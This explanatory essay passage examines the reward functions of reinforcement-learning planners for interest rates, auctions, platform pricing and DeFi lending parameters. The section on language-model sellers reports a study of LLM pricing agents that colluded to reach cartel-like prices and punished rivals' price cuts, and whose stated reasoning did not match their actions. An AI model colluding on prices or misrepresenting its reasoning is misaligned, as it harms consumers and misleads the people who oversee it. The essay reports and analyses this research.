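Interest rates are a more natural fit for the method, because economists had already written the aim as a formula. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less, which slows inflation but costs jobs. The usual way to score the outcome is a loss, which the bank tries to keep low. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, use a typical one:

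loss = a × (inflation − 2)² + b × (unemployment − 4.5)² + c × (change in the interest rate)²

The planner's reward is the loss with a minus sign. The targets are 2% inflation and 4.5% unemployment, and the last term discourages abrupt moves. Because misses are squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Many versions replace unemployment with the output gap, the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below the level it could sustain.

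Wang, Feinstein and Chen set a to 1, b to 0.5 and c to 0.1, and concede that the weights are somewhat arbitrary. They can decide the answer. Suppose a central bank is choosing among three rates and its forecasters agree on what each would do. The figures are invented, and the small third term is left out:

| Interest rate | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss if b = 0.5 | Loss if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
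| 3% | 5% | 4.5% | 9 | 9 |
| 4% | 4% | 5.5% | 4.5 | **6** |
| 5% | 3% | 6.5% | **3** | 9 |

With a weight of 0.5 on unemployment, the bank should raise the rate to 5%. With a weight of 2, 4% is the best rate and 5% ties for worst. The best choice switches from 5% to 4% at a weight of 1. The model of the economy is the same in both cases, but unemployment ends up one percentage point higher with a weight of 0.5 than with a weight of 2.

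Because the formula squares the gap between unemployment and its 4.5% target, a rate of 3.5% adds as much to the loss as a rate of 5.5%. If inflation is on target and unemployment is below 4.5%, the planner therefore gains by putting people out of work until the rate reaches 4.5%. The loss already has a separate term for inflation, although economists often treat very low unemployment as a warning of inflation to come. The designer chose this formula, and the method works just as well with one that penalises only high unemployment.

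The loss function also doesn't measure who loses their job. Unemployment of 6.5% gets the same score whether the job losses are spread across the workforce or fall mostly on young construction workers, and whether people are out of work for a month or for two years. A version that uses the output gap instead of unemployment doesn't include jobs. The loss function also leaves out the effects on borrowers, whose payments rise with the interest rate, and on savers, whose income rises with it.

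A central banker could answer that the narrowness is deliberate. Legislatures give central banks a limited task and keep decisions about who should gain and lose for themselves, and central-bank independence relies on this division. Conventional research on the best interest rate has also used squared losses for decades, so a learning planner leaves out nothing that this research included. But a committee that reads the research can still consider a regional slump before it votes, while a planner that sets the rate directly can take the slump into account only if somebody has put it into the reward.

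### A planner trained on US data

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, describe their paper as the first to apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to this problem. They fitted equations to quarterly US data from 1987 to 2007 to predict inflation and the output gap from their recent values and recent interest rates. They fitted a linear version and a neural network version, which can represent effects whose size depends on the state of the economy. The neural network version fitted the data 35% better.

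Hinterlang and Tänzer then trained the planner in the fitted economy without giving it the equations. Each quarter it observed inflation and the output gap, set the interest rate, and received a reward for keeping inflation and the gap close to target. They trained some planners to produce a linear rule, in which the interest rate moves in fixed proportion to what the planner observes, and others to produce a nonlinear one.

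The main alternative was the kind of rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. In its best-known form it reads:

interest rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. If the neutral rate is 2%, inflation is 4% and output is 1% above its sustainable level, the rule gives an interest rate of 7.5%.

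Hinterlang and Tänzer simulated the period under each rule. All the learned rules did better than the common alternatives and the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. In the neural-network economy, the linear rules cut the loss by over 35% and the nonlinear ones by over 43%.

In those figures, the planner had a large advantage over the Federal Reserve. It was trained on equations estimated from the whole period, while officials in 1990 couldn't know what the data up to 2007 would show. Like the AI Economist, it was also trained to maximize the score used in the comparison, while the officials may have been weighing other things.

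The equations stay fixed whatever the planner does, but people who expect a sharper response to inflation may set prices and wages differently. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge this problem, known as the Lucas critique. As a check, they tested their linear rules in 11 standard economic models built by other researchers, and inflation and output generally varied less than under the common rules. This is the paper's best evidence that the rules are more than a good fit to one set of equations, but the test did not include the rules behind the 43% figure, which are not linear.

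In the fitted economy, only the planner learns. Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, where a household learns how much to work, spend and save while the central bank follows a fixed rule. Combining the two approaches would give monetary policy the two-level learning that tax researchers already use, but it would also make training hard to keep stable, as it is in the tax work.

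### Later central-bank learners

Flak (2025), in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, built a simulated US economy in which interest rates cannot fall below zero and the public's expectations of inflation can drift away from the target. The planner's loss depended on inflation, the output gap and swings in the interest rate. The planner cut expected losses by 10% to 50% compared with standard Taylor rules, depending on the set-up, and still outperformed them when it could observe only current inflation and the output gap.

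The learned rule also kept interest rates higher on average than Taylor's original rule and held the economy slightly below its potential. Flak suggests that this may be insurance against sudden inflation. If so, it leaves some people without work or with lower pay than they would otherwise have had. A legislature might accept that trade-off, but here it resulted from training without anybody proposing it.

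Wang, Feinstein and Chen tested whether more sophisticated learning algorithms do better. They fitted a linear model to US data from 1955 to 2025 and used it to train a range of algorithms over simulated periods of up to 20 years. One of the simplest sorted the economy into 1,512 coarse situations and kept a table of how well cutting, holding or raising the rate had worked in each. It had the best average total score, −615 (higher is better). A deep learning algorithm that replaced the table with a neural network scored −681, the Taylor rule −683, and never changing the rate −715.

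The ranking is limited evidence that simpler methods work better. Scores varied so much from run to run that the researchers call the gap between the first two negligible, and another table-based method came last, at −786. The simulated economy had only four variables and linear equations, so there was little complex structure for a neural network to learn. The researchers also trained and tested every learner in the same fitted model, and they conclude that such systems are not ready to guide monetary policy directly.

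All of the winning rule's improvement over the Taylor rule came from inflation. Its loss from inflation was 8.63 per quarter, against 9.85 for the Taylor rule, but its loss from unemployment was slightly higher, at 2.62 against 2.56. The choice of weight did not determine which of these two rules ranked higher, because the weight on unemployment would have to be about 20 times larger before the Taylor rule came out ahead. However, a planner trained under such a weight would have learned a different rule.

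For the euro area, Rawat reports a 2025 study by Khundadze and Semmler, whose planner manages inflation, the output gap and debt in a model with a northern and a southern bloc. On average, the planner stabilised the two blocs at least as well as a conventional method that recalculates its plan every period, and it did better when a shock hit one bloc harder than the other. It also learned to move money between the blocs, as a by-product of steadying inflation, output and debt. Whether taxpayers in one bloc should support those in the other is among the most disputed questions in European politics.

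## How has it been used for market rules and blockchain protocols?

Companies make many of the rules that people trade under. An online marketplace decides which sellers its shoppers see, and a lending application sets how much users can borrow against a deposit. These rule-makers can change a setting without passing a law, and they can choose their own aim, which may be profit.

### Selling to one buyer at a time

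In a sequential price mechanism, the seller approaches one buyer at a time, quotes a price for each remaining item, and lets the buyer take whatever they want. In *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, Brero, Eden and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to choose which buyer to approach next and what prices to quote. The planner can take into account what earlier buyers did, and it receives its reward only at the end of the sale.

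The simulated buyers don't need to learn. Each buyer sees the prices once, and its best choice is to take the items worth most to it after subtracting the price. The researchers could program that behaviour directly, which avoids the unstable two-level learning of the tax systems.

One of their examples has a single item and two buyers, each of whom values it at either 1 or 3 with equal probability. The planner doesn't know either buyer's value. To get the item to whoever values it most, the planner should offer it to the first buyer at a price of 2 and, if that buyer refuses, give it to the second for free. The item is then worth 2.5 on average to the buyer who gets it. If the price is 0 for both buyers, the first always takes the item and the average is 2. If the price is 2 for both, the item goes unsold when both value it at 1, and the average is 2.25.

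Brero, Eden and colleagues prove that no single price can do as well as the pair of prices, so maximising welfare here requires charging different prices to two buyers who look identical to the seller. The second buyer gains 1 on average after paying, and the first only 0.5. The reward doesn't reflect this difference because it adds up the value of the items and ignores payments. Choosing the order by lot would give both buyers the same chance of going second, but it would not raise the reward.

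If the reward is revenue instead, the planner should charge both buyers 3, assuming that a buyer who values the item at 3 will pay that much:

| Reward | Price to first buyer | Price to second buyer | Average value of the sale | Average revenue | Average gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 2 | 0 | **2.5** | 1 | 1.5 |
| Revenue | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | **2.25** | 0 |

The planner can also maximise the value that the worst-off buyer receives. With one item this reward is useless, since some buyer always gets nothing and the score is always 0. With more items it works, but the planner must track how earlier buyers fared as well as which buyers and items remain. When buyers' valuations are unrelated, a planner that maximises welfare or revenue needs to track only the remaining buyers and items.

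Suppose a cautious plan would leave the worst-off of the remaining buyers with either 5 or 1, and a risky plan would leave that buyer with either 10 or 0, with both outcomes of each plan equally likely. If an earlier buyer received only 2, the cautious plan is better, with an average score of 1.5 against 1. If every earlier buyer received at least 20, the risky plan is better, with an average score of 5 against 3.

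The researchers tested sales of five identical items to 20 buyers whose valuations tended to rise and fall together. A planner that could see the earlier prices did substantially better than the best fixed prices, and better than giving the items away in random order. In five further cases, designed so that theory predicted which kind of rule would be best, the planner learned an optimal rule. The reported results average the best three of six training runs, so a planner trained only once might do worse.

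### Keeping pricing algorithms from colluding

Online sellers increasingly let algorithms set their prices. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and others, algorithms that learned from their profits kept prices high without any agreement. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, note that this is unlikely to break competition law and propose that the platform prevent it. Their planner controls the "buy box", the part of a web page that determines which sellers a shopper can buy from. In each period, it uses the sellers' prices to set a threshold and hides every seller whose price is above it.

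The reward is consumer surplus, the benefit that shoppers get beyond what they pay:

surplus = μ × log(sum of e^((quality − price)/μ) over the sellers shown + e^(q₀/μ))

Here μ measures how much shoppers' tastes differ, and q₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. Surplus rises when prices fall and when shoppers have more sellers to choose from. The second effect matters because earlier rules, which Justin Johnson and others wrote by hand, hindered collusion but left each shopper with a single seller.

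Each training run has two phases. In the first, the sellers adapt to the platform's rule while the planner receives no reward. In the second, the sellers stop learning, and the planner's reward at every step is the consumer surplus. This prevents the planner from getting credit for a rule that works only until the sellers adjust to it. Planners trained without freezing the sellers or seeing their internal data, as a real platform would have to do, produced similar results.

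Brero, Lepore and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold just above the sellers' costs gives shoppers nearly the largest possible surplus. But if the threshold is 1.05, a seller whose costs rise from 1 to 1.10 can sell only at a loss. The learned rules are meant to handle such changes better, and the researchers report that these rules outperformed the hand-written ones and still worked when sellers' costs changed.

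A platform's owner might not want the same outcome as its shoppers. The table applies the formula to two sellers with costs of 1 and a quality of 2, with μ at 0.25 and q₀ at 0:

| Price charged by both sellers | Consumer surplus | Sellers' profit | Value of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (cost) | **1.18** | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1.47 (ordinary competition) | 0.72 | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| 1.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 | **1.48** |
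| 1.92 (cartel) | 0.33 | **0.67** | 1.41 |

A planner rewarded with consumer surplus pushes prices towards 1.00. A platform that takes a percentage of sales earns the most when the price is 1.73, ignoring any effect of its commission on sellers' prices. The platform would so have a reason to break up a full cartel, but not to restore ordinary competition.

Consumer surplus also leaves out sellers' profits. The simulated sellers can't leave the platform, but a real seller with rent to pay could not stay in business by selling at cost.

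### What platforms optimise in practice

Rawat includes marketplaces among the areas where reinforcement learning is already in use. One such system, an advertising auction, came close to everyday use. Advertisers bid for places on a web page, and the platform turns each bid into a score to rank the advertisements. In the usual design, a generalised second-price (GSP) auction, each winner pays the lowest amount that would have kept its place.

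*Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising* (2020) replaced the scoring formula with a neural network trained to improve several measures of performance at once. The training penalises the network for giving an advertisement a lower score when its bid is higher, since advertisers could exploit that. The researchers, who had some funding from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, tested the auction offline and online on a real e-commerce advertising platform.

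Other projects were tested only in simulation. In *Speeding up the Metabolism in E-commerce by Reinforcement Mechanism Design* (2018), He and Da of Alibaba trained a planner to decide how much exposure each product gets. The planner follows each product from introduction to decline and maximises the platform's short-term and long-term return. *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2017) used learning to set reserve prices, the lowest prices at which a search engine will sell an advertisement. In simulations based on real bids from a major Chinese search engine, the method greatly increased revenue.

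He and Da argue that pursuing long-term return also helps the platform's participants to develop healthily. They have a point, because a platform that ruins its sellers eventually loses its own income. But such a reward counts sellers and shoppers only as far as they affect the owner's return, so their main protection is competition. In the two-buyer example, the revenue-maximising planner left the buyers with no gain, which it could not have done if another shop had sold the same item for 2. People can't switch to another tax authority nearly as easily, so a public planner's reward has to include more of what they care about.

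### Sellers that run on language models

The sellers in Brero, Lepore and colleagues' simulation were simple learners that kept a table of how well each price had worked. Companies are starting to use language models to set prices and trade. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether such agents collude. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts them. Tran and Yu therefore copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared how its rival behaved in the copy and in the original.

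The table-based learners did punish a rival's price cut, lowering their own prices by 1.3 times the original cut. Small language models learned different pricing strategies depending on the rival they trained against. Those trained against copies of themselves charged their costs plus a fixed markup, whatever the rival charged. Those trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish cuts. Those trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts.

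Tran and Yu then paired trained agents with their own copies. Agents that had learned to avoid retaliation and agents that had learned to match price cuts both charged twice their costs and earned about as much as a cartel. Only the agents that matched price cuts could enforce those prices, and they did so in four of nine training runs. With so few runs, the true share of runs could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

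Language models that had instructions but no such training rarely punished. Only one of nine pricing agents, GPT-5.2, did so, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of its eight sessions. In a simulated asset market, no model punished unless the researchers told it to. Some traders looked competitive in a thin market and collusive in a deep one only because they hardly adjusted their orders to the market's size. The agents' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their behavior, since open-weight pricing agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

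A platform rule trained against table-based learners may therefore meet sellers that behave differently. A price threshold would still hide an expensive seller, whatever the reason for its price. But it lowers prices only if the seller reacts to losing sales, and a language model that follows a fixed markup might not. Tran and Yu point out that high prices caused by an enforced cartel need a different remedy from high prices caused by agents misreading the market. They studied markets with two pricing firms and trained only small models, so their results do not show how the strongest commercial agents would behave.

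### Borrowing against a deposit

Lending protocols use code on a blockchain to do part of a bank's job. People deposit cryptocurrencies into shared pools, and others borrow from the pools and pay interest. Nobody checks a borrower's credit history, so borrowers must first deposit assets worth more than the loan.

The collateral factor, a protocol parameter, determines how much of a deposit counts towards a loan. In their paper on the *Auto.gov* system (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), Xu, Feng and colleagues give the example of a user with $100 in a pool with a factor of 0.2 and $50 in a pool with a factor of 0.8. This user can borrow up to 100 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8 = $60. If falling prices push the limit below the amount borrowed, other users may repay some of the loan and take some of the collateral in return, which is called liquidation.

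Holders of a protocol's governance tokens usually vote on its collateral factors. In January 2021, users of Aave, a large lending protocol, debated a change to one risk parameter for almost three weeks before rejecting it. Xu and colleagues wanted a faster way to set collateral factors.

Their simulator has one pool for ether, one for a coin pegged to the US dollar, and one for an invented token whose price swings widely. At each of 600 steps, the planner can raise, lower or keep the collateral factor of each pool. No single change may exceed 2.5%, a limit meant to give the community time to notice and correct a bad decision. One simulated user represents the whole market and follows fixed rules for depositing, borrowing, repaying and withdrawing while the planner learns.

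The planner's reward is based on the protocol's net position:

net position = cash in the pools + loans users owe − deposits owed to users − bad debt

If the pools hold 40 in cash, users owe 70 and the protocol owes depositors 100, the protocol's net position is 10. If it then can't recover 15 of the 70, its net position falls to −5 and it is bankrupt. The reward at each step is the change in the protocol's net position minus the change in that of an otherwise identical protocol whose factors all stay at 0.8. Both protocols face the same prices, so the subtraction removes some of the effect of luck without changing which actions are best. The planner also loses points for invalid actions, such as raising a factor above 1.

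Xu and colleagues chose this reward because the protocol belongs to its token holders, whose tokens gain value when it makes a profit. They acknowledge the choice is somewhat arbitrary and mention the number of users and the average duration of deposits as alternatives. Borrowers and depositors affect the chosen reward only through the protocol's finances.

### How Auto.gov performed under attack

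In a price oracle attack, an attacker briefly drives up the price of a thinly traded token, borrows against the token, and never repays. Xu and colleagues cite losses of $8 million at bZx Protocol in 2020 and $130 million at Cream Finance in 2021. Their simulator includes three such attacks at random points in each run, raising the invented token's price 200-fold each time. A deposit worth 100 with a collateral factor of 0.8 normally supports a loan of 80, but during an attack it supports a loan of 16,000. The attacker can empty the other pools before the price returns to normal.

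In runs without attacks, the trained planner's net position was about 10% higher than that of the fixed factors. With attacks, it was more than 60% higher. Each figure comes from a single run that the researchers selected from late in training for its high score. The protocol's bankruptcy rate is better evidence. It fell sharply as the planner trained but stayed about the same with fixed factors.

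But the fixed factors were easy to beat. They let users borrow against 80% of the volatile token's value, while competing lenders in the simulator set the token's factor at 0, meaning they don't accept it as collateral. A factor of 0 defeats the attack because users can't borrow against the token, whatever its price. The researchers did not report a test of fixed factors at the competitors' levels, so it is unclear how much of the 60% depended on learning.

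In another test, on historical prices with no added attacks, the planner made 14% more profit than the best alternative and ten times as much as the fixed factors. The best alternative adjusted the factors to recent price volatility. According to the published description, it lowered a factor when the calculated target was well above the current value and raised it when the target was well below. If this isn't a misprint, the alternative moved the factors away from their targets.

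In that test, the planner changed the factors only during the first few steps. The simulated user becomes more cautious after every change, so the planner learns to make few of them. This weakens the argument that voting is too slow, since token holders could have voted on settings that hardly changed after those first steps.

Xu and colleagues also say that one advantage of reinforcement learning is that it accounts for long-term consequences. But their planner gives each step half the weight of the one before, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one.

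### Who loses in a liquidation?

Real protocols pay a bonus to users who carry out liquidations. If the bonus is 5%, a user who repays $50 of somebody else's loan receives collateral worth $52.50. The extra $2.50 comes from the borrower. Xu and colleagues leave the bonus out because it only moves money between users and doesn't directly affect the protocol's net position. Their model uses one user to represent the whole market, so that user would be paying the $2.50 to themselves.

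The planner's own decisions can cause such losses. Suppose the user in the earlier example has borrowed the full $60, and the planner lowers the second factor from 0.8 to 0.78, which is within its limit for one step. The user can now borrow only $59. Auto.gov uses the same factor to decide when liquidation begins, so the loan can be liquidated even though no price has moved. On a real protocol that worked this way, the borrower could lose collateral. In the simulation, the user repays the excess, with outside money if necessary, and borrows more cautiously afterwards. The planner's reward reflects the resulting loss of business, but not the collateral a real borrower could lose.

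A fairer reward formula would not solve this problem, because the worst-off user and the average user are the same when the simulation has only one user. The designers would first have to simulate users with different deposits and debts. The preprint *Auto.gov* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) suggested adding multiple users with different amounts of capital and appetites for risk, though to make the simulator more realistic.

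Macroeconomists often use a single representative agent, and this simplification is reasonable if the only aim is to keep the protocol solvent. Even then, it leaves out the bonus's role in getting liquidators to act quickly. If the bonus is too small, unpaid loans can turn into bad debt.

The preprint also argues that automation would stop a few large token holders from controlling the outcome. They would no longer vote on each change, but the planner's objective would still be to raise the value of their tokens. The journal version adds a warning that whoever trains the planner could bias it for their own profit.

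### Learned interest rates

Interest rates on lending protocols usually follow a formula based on utilisation, the share of deposits on loan. The borrowing rate rises slowly up to a target level of utilisation and steeply above it. For example, a pool might charge 5% at its target utilisation of 80%, and 15% at 90%. The higher rate encourages borrowers to repay, so that depositors can withdraw their money.

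Qu, Gogol and colleagues (2025), in *From Rules to Rewards*, trained planners to set these rates using daily records from four Aave pools between March 2021 and February 2025. The planners learned entirely from the records, without a simulator. Their reward was:

reward = −a × (utilisation − target)² − b × borrowing rate + b × λ × deposit rate − c × (sum of squared rate changes)

Unlike Auto.gov's reward, this one includes both borrowers and depositors, and λ sets how much a higher deposit rate counts relative to a lower borrowing rate. Under Aave's usual formula, if utilisation is 80% and the protocol keeps 10% of the interest, the deposit rate is 0.72 times the borrowing rate. The two middle terms then favour lower rates if λ is below about 1.39 and higher rates if it is above. Setting λ is therefore a choice between two groups of users, but Qu and colleagues describe it as one of several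 technical settings to adjust during training.

The learned planner can also change the two rates separately, and the reward has no term for the protocol's income, so the formula doesn't prevent it from setting rates that give depositors more than borrowers pay. For the best-performing planner, the only safeguard was an additional training penalty for departing from Aave's past decisions.

That planner raised rates faster than Aave's formula did during the collapse of the FTX exchange in November 2022, and it briefly raised deposit rates when the USDC coin lost its dollar peg in March 2023. Both events were in its training data, so these results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar crisis. It also set higher typical deposit rates in the ether pools, which Qu and colleagues count as an improvement for depositors, though borrowers have to pay for those rates.

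Qu and colleagues also credit the planner with better protection against bad debt, but they infer this from the size and timing of its rate changes and did not measure unpaid loans. Their reliance on past records is also open to the Lucas critique. Even though the reward penalised rate changes, the planner's rates were more volatile than Aave's. The difference was at most 1.57% over the whole period, but it reached 84% for one deposit rate during 2024. The researchers also warn that the planner has no hard safety limits and that its decisions are difficult to interpret.

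### Simpler forms of automation

Companies have also offered to automate these decisions. In the early years of lending protocols, people often set important parameters on video calls where the loudest voices prevailed, according to The Block's *Gauntlet's Tarun Chitra wants to de-risk DeFi with an automated governance platform*. Chitra, whose company Gauntlet was introducing a platform to automate such decisions, described much of the process as "putting a finger to the wind".

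Qu and colleagues describe several systems from another company, Chaos Labs, which rely on simpler methods than reinforcement learning. One proposed formula for interest rates is:

new rate = old rate + α × (utilisation − target utilisation) + β × (volatility − target volatility)

For the Venus lending protocol, Chaos Labs used past data to forecast risk, sort borrowers into risk groups, and simulate thousands of market movements. Chaos Labs' Edge Risk Oracles combine live risk monitoring with automatic changes to a protocol's parameters. This account is second-hand and needs some caution, because the same appendix describes Auto.gov's reward and levers differently from Xu and colleagues' own paper.

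The Chaos Labs formula does not look ahead as a learned planner can, but a token holder who knows its two weights and two targets can calculate the next rate by hand and argue for a different weight. Qu and colleagues' neural network has no comparable number for someone who disagrees with its rate to dispute.

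## Which political values does a single number leave out?

The AI Economist's score of equality times productivity looks like a compromise between sharing wealth and creating it. Multiplying it out reveals a more specific value judgement. The formulas that Zheng and colleagues use for equality and the Gini index combine into:

score = total coins − (sum of the gaps between all pairs of workers) / (N − 1)

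Now rank the workers from poorest (k = 1) to richest (k = N). Worker k is richer than k − 1 others and poorer than N − k others. An extra coin for that worker adds 1 to the total, widens k − 1 gaps and narrows N − k gaps. Its effect on the score is therefore:

weight of worker k's coin = 1 − ((k − 1) − (N − k)) / (N − 1) = 2(N − k) / (N − 1)

The score multiplies each worker's coins by that worker's weight and adds the results. With four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, so the richest worker's coins add nothing to the score.

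If four workers have 10 coins each, the score is 20 + 13.3 + 6.7 + 0 = 40. If one of them has 50 coins instead, the score is still 40. The original formula gives the same result, because the total doubles from 40 to 80 while equality falls from 1 to 1/2. A planner trained on this score therefore has no reason to prefer that the richest worker keep the extra 40 coins rather than that they disappear. The richest worker's income affects the score only through taxes and purchases that bring coins to the other three.

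The weights also depend only on rank. Suppose four workers have 5, 10, 1,000 and 2,000 coins. Moving a coin from the richest to the second richest raises the score by 2/3, and so does moving a coin from the second poorest to the poorest. Someone concerned mainly with poverty is unlikely to value the two transfers equally.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a closely related measure, average income multiplied by one minus the Gini index. The handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains it as the lower of two randomly drawn incomes, on average. Sen's version allows the same person to be drawn twice, while the AI Economist's score amounts to drawing two different people. The richest person is never the poorer of two different people, which is why their weight is zero. The table multiplies Sen's measure by the number of workers to put it on the same scale:

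| | Equality × productivity | Sen's measure × 4 | Plain sum of coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the poorest worker's coin | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Second poorest | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Second richest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Richest | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Score for 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Score for 10, 10, 10, 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 |

In a large population the first two columns become almost identical. Under either measure, a coin counts about 2 for the poorest person, 1 for the person in the middle, and 0.2 for someone richer than 90% of the population. Many people would defend weights like these, but the weights are much more specific than "a balance between equality and productivity".

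### A "utilitarian" score that falls when someone gains

Zheng and colleagues' other score is a "utilitarian" sum weighted by inverse income. It sometimes falls when a change benefits one person and harms nobody, although plain utilitarianism always favours such a change.

Suppose four workers have 10, 10, 10 and 100 coins, and leave labour out of the calculation. With η at 0.23, the value in Zheng and colleagues' 2021 preprint, the weighted score is 7.55. If the richest worker has 200 coins instead, the weighted score falls to 7.48, while the unweighted sum of utilities rises from 62.8 to 94.5.

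The score falls because the weights always add up to 1 and change with the workers' coins. Doubling the richest worker's coins cuts that worker's weight from 3.2% to 1.6%, while their utility rises by only 73%. The other three workers' weights grow, which pulls the average towards their lower utilities. This could not happen if the designer fixed the weights in advance. In the example, the score is highest when the richest worker has just over 80 coins. The effect is small, and in a full simulation the richest worker's earnings would also benefit the others through taxes and trade. Still, few utilitarians would accept a formula whose score can fall when one worker gains and nobody else loses.

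Curry and colleagues made a similar choice in one version of their economy, where the government maximises a single score that adds the utility of worker-consumers to the profits of firms. They multiplied profits by 0.0025 to make them comparable with utility, and mention this in a list of implementation details. At that rate, an extra 1,000 in profit adds 2.5 to the score. A worker who goes from consuming none of a good to consuming two units adds about 1.9, and goods start at a price of 1,000 each. In one set of training runs, firms' rewards rose further once the government began to learn, which Curry and colleagues attribute to the inclusion of profits in social welfare. Some conversion rate is unavoidable, since profits are measured in money and utility has no natural unit. But the rate determines how much the government favours firms over workers, so choosing it is as political as choosing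 a tax rate.

### Why the route to the final score may not count

At each step, the AI Economist's planner receives the change in social welfare since the previous step. Writing W₀ for welfare at the start and W_H for welfare at the end, the rewards add up to:

(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_H − W_{H−1}) = W_H − W₀

Without discounting, the intermediate welfare terms cancel and the objective reduces to welfare at the end of the run, as Zheng and colleagues note in their 2020 preprint.

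Suppose welfare starts at 0 in two societies. In one it rises to 40, 80 and then 120. In the other it rises to 40, falls to 10 and then recovers to 120. If the reward at each step is the change in welfare, the first society's rewards are 40, 40 and 40, and the second's are 40, −30 and 110. Both add up to 120, so the collapse has no effect on the total.

In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues gave each step's reward 0.998 times the weight of the one before. Seen from the start of a run, a gain at the end of the first tax year has a weight of 0.82, and the same gain at the end of the tenth has a weight of 0.14. The researchers say they chose a factor below 1 for its practical benefits and did not otherwise tune it. In a real tax system, weighting an early gain six times as heavily as a late one would be a choice between people at different stages of life, and between generations.

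Other designers score a society's path differently. Curry and colleagues' planner is rewarded with the level of welfare at every step, so without discounting the two societies above would score 240 and 170. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer choose economic growth, equality, social welfare or a mixture as the government's aim. Its growth objective adds up the percentage change in output in each period. If output falls from 100 to 80 and then returns to 100, the changes are −20% and +25%, which add up to +5%, while an economy that stays at 100 scores 0. Unless discounting is heavy, this objective ranks a recession followed by a recovery above stability. A planner could exploit this only if its taxes could push output down and then let it recover, but a designer who chose "growth" would probably not expect the objective to reward that.

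### What two histories with the same score can hide

Even a score that counts every step of a history includes only the quantities in its formula. In the AI Economist these are coins and, for weighted utility, labour. Two histories with the same coins and labour at every step get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. The score therefore omits any value that would give a reason to prefer one of these histories to the other.

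Consent is one value that a single number leaves out. The score is the same whether a worker gives 20 coins to a poorer neighbour or a tax takes the coins and transfers them. People who support the tax may still think that the difference matters, and that it is a reason to ask taxpayers for their agreement through elections.

Another value left out is desert, the idea that people should receive what they have earned. If the hardest worker and an idle one swapped all their coins, equality times productivity would not change, because the formula uses only the ranked list of holdings. Weighted utility does favour giving the larger sum to the harder worker, but only because a worker with more coins has a smaller weight, so their labour subtracts less from the score. Zheng and colleagues' 2020 preprint mentions a rival principle from tax theory, associated with Gregory Mankiw, that a person's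 tax should match the benefits they receive. Their simulator couldn't apply this principle in any interesting way, because its government provides no roads, schools or police and everyone receives the same payment.

The score also leaves out promises. Nothing holds the planner to last year's tax schedule. Suppose the planner keeps taxes low for nine years and raises them sharply in the tenth and last, after workers have planned around low rates. Breaking that expectation lowers the score only if workers respond by producing less, and they have little time left to do so. In the climate simulation by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues, broken promises did lower the score, because the researchers subtracted a penalty for them.

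A system's rules can protect equal standing even when its reward function leaves it out. All workers in the AI Economist face the same tax schedule, so two people with the same income in a year pay the same tax. This is because the planner can't set a separate rate for each person. The score would not penalise taxing them differently if that raised welfare. In the two-buyer sale designed by Brero, Eden and colleagues, maximising welfare required charging different prices to buyers who looked identical. Designers can protect a value by restricting what the planner can do, but only if they think of that value beforehand.

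Finally, a score based on coins and labour does not account for people being experimented on. This hardly matters while the taxpayers are programs, but it does if a planner learns from real taxpayers. Zheng and colleagues point out that tax experiments in the real world raise ethical questions, and their simulator avoids exposing people to a billion steps of trial and error.

### A state that optimises its taxes

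Mökander and Schroeder imagine a reinforcement learning system that sets taxes in a country with broad agreement on reducing economic inequality. They admit that this agreement is unlikely, and they do not recommend the system. Policymakers first define a goal, which might combine Gini indices for income and wealth. They then give the system control over what is taxed, at what rates, and with which exemptions and credits. The system also receives detailed data on people's finances, attitudes and behaviour, including how individuals and groups respond to particular taxes.

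The system tries different taxes on the population, observes the effects in real time and keeps revising the rules. Unlike the AI Economist, it puts each new tax into effect automatically. It would need every financial transaction to be digital and linked to a national database, a condition that even Sweden does not meet.

Mökander and Schroeder see the system as the latest stage of what the German sociologist Max Weber called rationalisation, the long process in which rules based on logic and efficiency replace tradition. Medieval towns and villages often owed taxes collectively, in amounts based on custom or rules of thumb, and local nobles administered the taxes. Modern states replaced these arrangements with explicit rules for the whole population and a bureaucracy to apply them. The process reflects a faith that people can, in Weber's words, "master all things by calculation".

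Weber called this kind of reasoning "instrumental rationality", which means finding the most calculable and efficient way to reach a given end. He contrasted it with value rationality, which Mökander and Schroeder describe as the idea that some human choices should be exempt from such calculation. Weber recognised that bureaucracy brings efficiency and equal treatment, but feared that its rules would become an "iron cage" with little room for individual freedom. Mökander and Schroeder are less pessimistic, since a well-run bureaucracy can also leave people freer in their private lives.

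Reinforcement learning closely fits the description of instrumental rationality because it takes the end as given and searches for the best means. Mökander and Schroeder make three criticisms, all of a system that works exactly as its designers intended.

### Testing the three charges

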